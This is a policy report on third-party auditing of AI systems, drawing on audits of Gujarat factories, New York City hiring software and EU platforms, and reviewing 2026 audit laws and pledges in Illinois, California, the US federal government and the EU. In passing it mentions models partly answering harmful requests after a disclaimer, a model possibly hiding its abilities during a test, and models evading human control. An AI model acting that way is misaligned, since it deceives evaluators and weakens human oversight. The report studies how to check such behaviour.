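| International test of AI agents, with tasks from Kenya | Shared | Institutions outside Africa | Minimal |
| AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages | African-led | Institutions outside Africa | Partial |
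| SAfriSenti, from two South African universities | African-led | African-led | High |

In the agent test, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated material into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published records do not show Kenya running any of the models. Kenya could therefore have a local danger included in the test, but it is unclear whether it could have repeated the test alone after a model changed.

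No project in which Africans controlled the design but not the resources reached more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues admit that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The pattern still suggests that resources are the obstacle. All twelve projects relied on time-limited resources. AfroBench depended on free credits from two providers, and IrokoBench, another benchmark for African languages, depended on five short-term sources, each requiring a separate application.

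Expensive hardware is not always the barrier. A study led from Barcelona ran on a single consumer-grade graphics chip, using ultrasound scans from hospitals in five African countries. The hospitals' staff are credited for collecting the images, but none of them designed the evaluation or analysed the results. SAfriSenti relied on university computers, some rented capacity and volunteers, without outside funding. National wealth does not fully explain the division of work either. Canada also has no documented role in running models in the three international exercises, although it may have chosen this.

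In the agent test, the automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Native speakers are most likely to notice a bad score, but the institutes that led the exercise had built the scoring tools. In the earlier test of ten languages, models sometimes gave part of a harmful answer in Kiswahili after a disclaimer, and Kenyan annotators were needed to analyse this. Some of the African benchmarks are translations or adaptations of English ones, so a low score may reflect an awkward question rather than a weak model.

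Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have the right to publish. They also recommend that funding and access last several years. A developer could provide the access fairly cheaply because the same interface serves customers everywhere, but long-term funding for local institutes would have to come mainly from governments and foundations.

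Without local testers, an AI system's faults in a particular language may go unreported. AlgorithmWatch reports in *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* that its research on German state elections substantially improved Microsoft Copilot's safeguards against election misinformation in German. But the group found that barriers to accessing data greatly restricted its work on other chatbots, even though it is an established organisation in a rich country with a widely spoken language.

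## What earlier audit regimes show about scope, payment and independence

A legal duty can give testers the data that companies withhold from groups like AlgorithmWatch, but it doesn't guarantee that the audits will be honest, or even that companies will commission them. Researchers have closely studied some earlier audits that governments made compulsory. The best evidence on payment comes from factories in western India. New York City's law on hiring software shows how much a law's scope matters, and the European Union's audits of online platforms show what auditors do when a law leaves its standards vague.

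### Who pays the auditor: factories in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid only about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, so some auditors were probably not taking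 all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
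4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also re-checked some factories that had stayed under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 percent of these factories as above the legal limit, but 59 percent of the re-checks were above it. About 73 percent of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, compared with 19 percent of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limits.

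The new system made such false reports about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories that had not chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives, not from choosing better auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. But the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. This is probably because accurate reports changed what factories did mainly where the regulator was likely to punish them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent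 where pollution was only slightly above the limit.

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could simply keep the higher fee, and without random assignment, factories could still look for a lenient auditor. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. The researchers estimate the reform's cost at about $1,300 per factory and, tentatively, its benefits at $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and warn that auditors and re-checkers might start to collude over time.

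### Would the same reform work for AI?

AI developers usually choose their assessors too, so the basic conflict of interest is the same. It also appears in finance. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

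The re-checks would be harder to copy for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. A second AI team could rerun some of the tests on a saved version of the model, or confirm that a safety review took place before release. But two honest teams may disagree about whether a model would give a beginner dangerous help with a weapon, because that is partly a matter of judgement. If their pay depended on agreement, auditors would have a reason to give the answer they expected from the other team.

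The small number of frontier developers also makes dishonest auditors harder to catch. Suppose an auditor falsifies its reports on ten factories, and each report has an independent 20 percent chance of a re-check that would expose it. The chance of getting caught at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. An auditor with only one client would face a 20 percent chance. A regulator of frontier AI should therefore re-check part of every audit instead of one audit in five. Randomly assigning auditors would also help less if only three or four organisations could do the work.

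A factory visit took about a day, while METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, so assigning a new team every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to get to know a client.

Central payment alone would do little for an organisation like METR, which accepts no fees from developers but needs their goodwill to get access. A legal right of access, with someone other than the developer choosing the assessor, would address that dependence more directly. Goyal and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. At one end, a few embedded evaluators have a lot of access, and at the other, a large number of auditors have little access but more independence. An embedded evaluator whom the developer could not dismiss might have some of the advantages of both.

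The auditors in Gujarat had a fixed list of pollutants to measure, so they could please a factory only by falsifying numbers. An AI assessor can please a developer by agreeing not to ask an awkward question, and re-checking its reported answers would not reveal the omission. The experiment is strong evidence that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for AI.

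### What the law covers: hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, calls it the world's first to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices.

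New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The audit must include a test for *disparate impact*, meaning that a tool produces much worse results for one group than for another, whether or not anyone intended this. The law treats this test as only one part of the audit, as the civil-liberties group NYCLU (2023) pointed out while the city was writing its detailed rules, but the published audits contain little else.

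The auditor compares outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of applicants the tool puts through to the next stage. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share who score above the median. Suppose a tool puts through 100 of 250 men (40 percent) and 60 of 200 women (30 percent). The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to look more closely but not proof of illegal discrimination.

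Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer may keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.30, as long as it publishes the result and the tool doesn't break other laws. A good ratio can also be misleading. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study's finding that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Combining data from different jobs is one way this could happen, as in this invented example.

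| Job | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60, for group B |
| Clerk | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.83, for group A |
| Both together | 150 of 300 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.00 |

The combined figures look perfectly equal, although group B does much worse among the engineers.

Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, since a ratio based on a few people is unreliable. *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted 20 percent of the ratios for this reason, mostly for Indigenous groups. The audits therefore don't show applicants from the smallest groups how the tool treats them.

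### Why so few employers published audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. With some help from the employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit. Real applicants would probably find fewer, since the researchers had trained the students to recognise the documents.

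These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because nobody outside knows which of them it covers. The researchers call this situation "null compliance" and give seven possible reasons for a missing document:

1. The employer doesn't use such a tool.
2. It doesn't know about the law.
3. It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool.
4. It is still looking or waiting for an auditor.
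5. It has had an audit but decided not to publish it.
6. It sends its notices to candidates by email or post.
7. It has published the documents where people can't easily find them.

Considerable evidence supports the third reason. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that employers can "sort of unilaterally opt out" of the law. SHRM, an association for human-resources staff, notes that the city narrowed the law's scope late in the drafting.

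Some evidence also supports the fifth reason. In a related interview study, several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many tools, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths threshold, but only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below it. One employer removed a report with two low ratios, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool. The pattern is consistent with employers hiding bad results, but the researchers could not prove that they did.

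An employer with a bad result had a reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which *Null Compliance* calculates as at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, the published ratio would be evidence for the plaintiff, and the city offered employers no protection against this. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, so employers now have less to fear from federal regulators, but applicants can still sue.

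The law also placed its duties on employers, although most of them rent the software from vendors. Employers and the auditors they hire usually don't have access to the tool's training data or inner workings. Some employers posted their vendor's report, so the 18 reports included only 13 different ones.

One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in the city because of the law, but still used them elsewhere. This helps applicants in the city only if the employer's human recruiters are less biased than the software, and the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

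### The review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective".

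The department relied mainly on complaints but received only two in two years. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on a technology vendor's blog, adds that only 3 of the comptroller's 12 test calls about the law reached the right place. Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, so a better phone line would not have helped much. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that disclosed nothing.

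The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. As in Gujarat, a second review showed how little the first had detected. However, *Null Compliance* notes that the law does not empower the department to investigate proactively, so poor work by its staff may not fully explain the difference.

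The department promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes the department's enforcement in general as increasingly aggressive, with more money and staff. Stronger enforcement may persuade more employers to publish audits, but it will not settle which tools the law covers. *Null Compliance* proposes covering every system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, no matter how the employer says it uses the result. It also suggests a central public collection of audit reports and a minimum acceptable impact ratio.

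The first proposal matters most for other AI laws. Whether a law applies should depend on facts a regulator can check, such as what a product does or how much revenue its developer has. If it depends on how a company describes its own decisions, the companies that most need an audit can avoid one.

### Whose standards: online platforms in the European Union

The scope of Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer, because the European Commission publishes a list of the very large platforms and search engines it covers. Each must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, such as explaining why it removed a post, keeping a public archive of adverts, and assessing and reducing risks to elections or children, as well as any commitments it has made under the Act's codes of conduct. The platform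 must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises.

The first reports became public in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the work. EY audited the services of Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. X used FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia used Holistic AI, a specialist firm.

For each duty, auditors can reach a positive conclusion, a positive conclusion with comments, or a negative one. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so several platforms failed overall after passing on nearly every duty. Readers can't tell from the overall opinion whether a platform has one faulty form or ignores serious risks, so they have to look at the conclusions on each duty.

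Auditors may decline to reach a conclusion if they explain why. In the first round, some did so on duties that the Commission was already investigating. Auditors have good reasons not to anticipate a regulator's decision, but these investigations often concerned the most disputed matters, such as how a platform protects children. As a result, those audits often lacked an independent conclusion where readers would have found one most useful.

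The Act's vague standards are a deeper problem. It requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against systemic risks, but doesn't specify how much reduction in a risk is enough. Under the Commission's rules, a platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor takes these into account when setting the audit criteria. An auditor with no better benchmarks may confirm only that the platform has met the ones it set for itself.

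Before the Act became law, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021) that auditors who depend on a few very large companies for business could come to serve those companies' interests. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann criticise such laws for giving established audit firms an opportunity to shape what an algorithmic audit is.

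The Act restricts conflicts of interest. An auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or do these audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The rules still allow other financial ties. EY, for example, also audits the accounts of both Google's parent company and Meta, so it has more than the platform audits to lose if it upsets either client. Gujarat's three-year limit was much stricter than the Act's ten, and auditors there still filed false reports.

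A large audit firm might be more careful than a small environmental auditor because it has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, but say recent US history shows that it isn't enough without oversight. In the EU, the Commission can investigate a platform regardless of what the auditor concluded, as it did before fining X in December 2025. These investigations are only a partial check on the audits, because the Commission can't examine every duty on every platform each year.

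### The choices a legislature has to make

| Choice | Gujarat, new system | New York City | EU platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | Researchers, by lottery | The employer | The platform |
| Who pays | A central fund | The employer | The platform |
| Who accredits auditors | The state regulator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who sets the criteria | The law, with numerical limits | The city sets the calculation but no pass mark | The law, partly through the platform's own benchmarks |
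| Who reads the report | The factory and the regulator | Anyone who can find it | Regulators; the public, with redactions |
| May the auditor also advise the client? | The audit itself includes recommendations | Not if it helped to develop or use the tool | Not on the audited matters for a year before and after |

Who picks the assessor probably matters more than who pays. An assessor picked by the developer has much the same reason to please the developer even if the fee comes from a central fund that the developer pays into. The source of the money matters less if an outside body picks the assessor and fixes the fee in advance. A lottery among all assessors would be unwise when their skills differ widely, but a regulator could draw at random from a short list of teams qualified for the particular audit.

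Accreditation can exclude people who lack the skills, but it can't make the rest honest. The dishonest auditors in Gujarat all had certificates. Desai, whose firm Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, complains that the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't define who may assess an AI company or what independence requires. She argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls. Neither group, she says, is automatically qualified to assess everything, which is a good argument for mixed teams.

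The disclosures and quality checks that Desai wants would help readers judge a report, but the developer would still choose and pay the assessor. She says the real test comes when an assessor finds something the developer would rather not hear. An assessor whose next contract depends on the developer would find that test hard to pass, even if the report disclosed every tie between them.

Desai also questions the objectivity of a firm that assesses controls it helped to design. An auditor who identifies a weakness should be able to recommend a repair, so a complete ban on advice would go too far. The problem arises when the auditor sells the repair and then certifies that it works. In AI, even a limited ban would reduce the number of available auditors, because no expert who helped a developer build its safeguards could audit them.

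What an audit can achieve depends on who reads it. New York expected job applicants to find the reports, understand them and apply elsewhere if they disliked the results. The Cornell students often couldn't find the reports, and *Null Compliance* concludes that none of the reports explained enough to guide an applicant's decision. Gujarat's reports went to a regulator that could close a factory. Sending an AI audit to a regulator with similar powers would make it more useful. But if nobody else can read it, the public can't tell whether the regulator has ignored a bad result, so at least the scope, main findings and required repairs should be public.

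In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compare audit systems in fields such as finance, health and the environment. They conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make AI companies accountable, and that much depends on the institutions around them. Their proposals include a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit, an oversight board to set standards for auditors and accredit them, and rules on what must happen after an audit.

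An incident system would have helped in New York, where the city waited for complaints from people who didn't know that software had rejected them. Such a system would work better for visible failures, such as a chatbot's dangerous advice, than for bias that appears only when someone compares thousands of applications. To find such bias, the oversight board would have to choose some audit targets itself, including companies nobody has complained about.

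## The audit requirements and pledges of 2026

Most of the American measures of 2026 let the developer choose its own auditor, and none creates the oversight board that Raji and colleagues proposed. The measures differ in what the auditor checks, who may read the result and what happens to a company that fails. Only Illinois requires developers of the most advanced models to undergo an audit.

### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

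Illinois legislators passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The Act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The developer of such a model needs an audit only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a large company from avoiding the audit by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. But the rule exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and sells little, even if its model is as dangerous as its rivals'. It must still publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents.

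Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* limits it to one section, under which a large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks;
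- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The last duty lets an auditor compare a company's public claims with its private records, as METR did at Anthropic. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections, so the auditor does not have to check them.

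A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades human control. The audit therefore does not cover a chatbot that gives thousands of voters the wrong deadline or hiring software that discriminates.

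The developer also writes much of what the auditor checks. The Act lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds. A company could set them very high, follow its own procedure exactly and get a clean report.

### The auditor's position

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must be competent, which includes having experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could presumably meet this condition by bringing in specialists.

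The Act doesn't require auditors to be accredited, limit how many years a developer may use the same auditor, or define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would clearly count as a financial interest, but a separate consulting contract or the free model access that METR accepts might not.

Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. This is an improvement on access by agreement. However, the Act doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, and it doesn't mention interviewing staff or testing a model.

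The developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. Auditors normally keep working papers so that a reviewer can see how they reached each conclusion. Without notes, a reviewer would have little to check, and the auditor could cite little evidence if the developer disputed a finding.

The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report, which the lead auditor signs, must also name everyone who took part, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the methods and kinds of information they used.

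The word "substantially" leaves much room for argument. Suppose a developer promises a safety review before every release and skips one review in twelve. An auditor might excuse this if the release was a minor update, but probably not if it was the company's most capable model.

### Who reads the report, and what a failure costs

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Under the Act, the developer sends the same redacted copy to the attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, although Cooley's account suggests that the state gets the full version. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it.

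The developer decides what to remove, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for at least five years. A regulator may therefore learn why text was removed without seeing it. Another section exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom-of-information requests. The drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of these reports, but the Act doesn't explain how.

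Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company violates the Act if it fails to have an audit or breaks its own framework, but not merely by receiving a critical audit report. The Act sets no penalty for careless auditors. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and 0.002 percent for one with revenue of $50 billion. The larger company has much more to fear from the published findings than from the fine, which gives it a reason to redact heavily.

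Large developers must retain an auditor from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, so the first auditors may have only a short record of compliance with the Illinois rules to examine. California, however, already requires similar frameworks. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. A developer could hire its auditor late in 2028 and receive the report well into 2029.

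### Auditing standards that do not exist yet

The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is an established term for the rules that the accountants' body AICPA writes for audits of financial statements. These rules cover matters including planning, evidence, record-keeping and the wording of an opinion.

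Some of these rules also apply to AI audits, such as those requiring auditors to be independent, collect enough evidence and record it. But rules for auditing financial accounts don't help an auditor decide how many prompts to try before concluding that a model can't assist with a weapon, or whether the model was hiding its abilities during the test.

Accountants have separate standards for examining things other than accounts. Under these, they may accept the work only if suitable criteria exist, which means criteria that are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. In Illinois, many of the criteria will come from the developer's framework, and a framework can be precise or vague. Compare two invented promises:

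- "Before each release, a team outside the product group tests the model for help with biological weapons, and the head of safety approves the results in writing."
- "We apply safeguards appropriate to the level of risk."

An auditor can check the first promise against test logs and signatures. Two competent auditors could disagree about the second, and an accountant might have to decline to give an opinion on it. The Act therefore gives developers a reason to be vague, since they can be penalized for breaking a promise, and a breach is hard to prove when the promise is vague. Developers must publish their frameworks, so critics can at least point out the vague ones.

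The Act doesn't direct any Illinois agency to write auditing standards. From 2029 the emergency management agency must report every year and may recommend changes to the law. Until someone else writes such standards, the first auditors, chosen by the developers, will largely decide what counts as accepted practice.

There is a reasonable case for the open wording, since test methods written into the law in 2026 would probably be out of date by the first audit in 2028. If auditors agree on good methods by then, the clause will require developers' auditors to use them, with no new vote needed. But the clause can't produce that agreement, and Bramwell's complaint that the law assumes a profession that doesn't exist still applies.

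### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

Two California laws of 9 September 2026 might supply some of the missing standards. The first, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026).

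Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and proposed methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, how they manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may accept payment from that company at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. It must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company. The agency will have to decide whether an evaluator that relies on a developer's free computing resources meets this condition.

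The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO for reasons such as misleading statements in an audit report or poor cybersecurity. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would benefit from lenient criteria. Rivalry between the companies might somewhat limit the pressure for lenient criteria, though they all have an interest in cheap audits.

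Hiring an IVO is voluntary under SB 813. The main incentive to do so is that an audit could help a company defend itself in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer could use a good audit to argue that it had been careful, but the injured person could still win, and would probably want to show the court the auditor's criticisms.

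The second law, AB 1405, deals with individual auditors and firms. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The public will be able to report misconduct by registered auditors, and the agency can remove an offender from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

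Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but that period does not appear in the legislature's summary of the final version. An auditor who hopes to work for the client next year has much the same reason to be lenient as one already negotiating a job. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of the independence and reporting rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

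The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that AI auditing has no objective standards, so a registry would encourage audits of uneven quality and breed distrust. The final dates partly address this concern, because the IVO criteria are due a year before registration becomes compulsory. But the registry covers more auditors than the IVO scheme, and a registered auditor need not be an IVO, so customers could easily mistake a registration number for proof of quality.

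California's IVO criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins. If California doesn't publish them until then, the first Illinois auditors will have signed contracts before they can use the criteria. If it publishes earlier, they could adopt the criteria as best practice, and California's law encourages its agency to accept similar audits done for other purposes.

Virginia has taken a smaller step with HB 797, which concerns a study of licensing. In December 2026 Engadget reported on another California proposal, the Assure Act, which is still a bill and so imposes no duties.

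### Federal testing before release

The US government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on AI and security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack, which helps explain why its tests focus on hacking.

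Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) and Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, both by law firms, describe the scheme. It has four parts:

1. Agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) develop a classified test of models' most advanced hacking abilities.
2. A developer may ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA has the final say, after consulting other officials.
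3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the government may see a model more than a month before the public does. This part of the order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or approval process. A developer can refuse to take part, or can take part and still release its model after an alarming result.

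Government testers have no fee to lose, and they can use classified knowledge that a private auditor lacks. But outsiders can't judge the tests. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration went through its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but declined to publish it. On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

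The government can sensibly keep its test questions secret, but secrecy about the rules is much harder to justify. It could publish what it tests for, how long testing takes and what it does with a bad result without revealing any questions.

The testers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the Commerce Department's testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division. A government tester is less likely than a hired auditor to fear losing a client, but it may hesitate to criticise a company the president favours or be too harsh on one he dislikes.

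A federal law could replace or override the state rules, which Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, is dated 2 June, the same day as the order. It is a discussion draft for comment, so it places no duties on developers.

Illinois has prepared for a federal law. A developer may follow designated federal rules instead of the Illinois ones if they cover the same risks and require similar incident reports and independent audits that are about as strict. For a developer that does so, breaking the federal rules would count as breaking the Illinois Act. A voluntary federal scheme can't meet these conditions, because it doesn't require an audit.

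### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord of 29 September, a pledge that creates no new legal requirements. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an outsider check it too, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu.

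The companies agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words Free Press Journal quotes. The auditor or evaluator assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and set some. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) give the following timetable.

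| What each company is to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the independent board committee for a compliance review | 31 January 2027 |

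Six companies therefore have four weeks to find auditors, and there are very few. They are to hire the auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due. Hiring early could help if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but an auditor that helps write them will later be judging its own advice.

The auditor's job in the accord is to check whether controls work as intended, which is close to what auditors do in other industries. The December statement instead has the auditor "monitor model safety", which suggests continuous work and a judgement about the models themselves. Neither text explains which job the companies are paying for.

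Desai has objected that the accord doesn't specify who may conduct the audits or what makes an auditor independent, so a company could presumably hire a firm that also sells it consulting. The published terms give the auditor no particular access and set no standard for the controls beyond the company's own intentions, so a company that intended very little could pass.

The auditor reports to the board committee, and the terms that Mascellino and Free Press Journal describe don't mention a report to a regulator or the public. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. If an auditor finds a serious fault, the committee is to make sure the company repairs it, but people outside the company might not know whether it did.

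State law might give the pledge some force. The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before the audits begin, and its ban on misleading statements about the management of catastrophic risk applies from that date. The attorney general could then sue a company that falsely told the public it had an independent auditor checking its safeguards against biological weapons, but could not sue a company for saying nothing.

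### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the American state laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois figure, regardless of the developer's revenue. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it fail, and reduce the risks it finds. The Act itself doesn't require an outsider to do any of this.

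The voluntary code of practice goes further. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model, as well as testing it themselves. A developer can skip the independent testing only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

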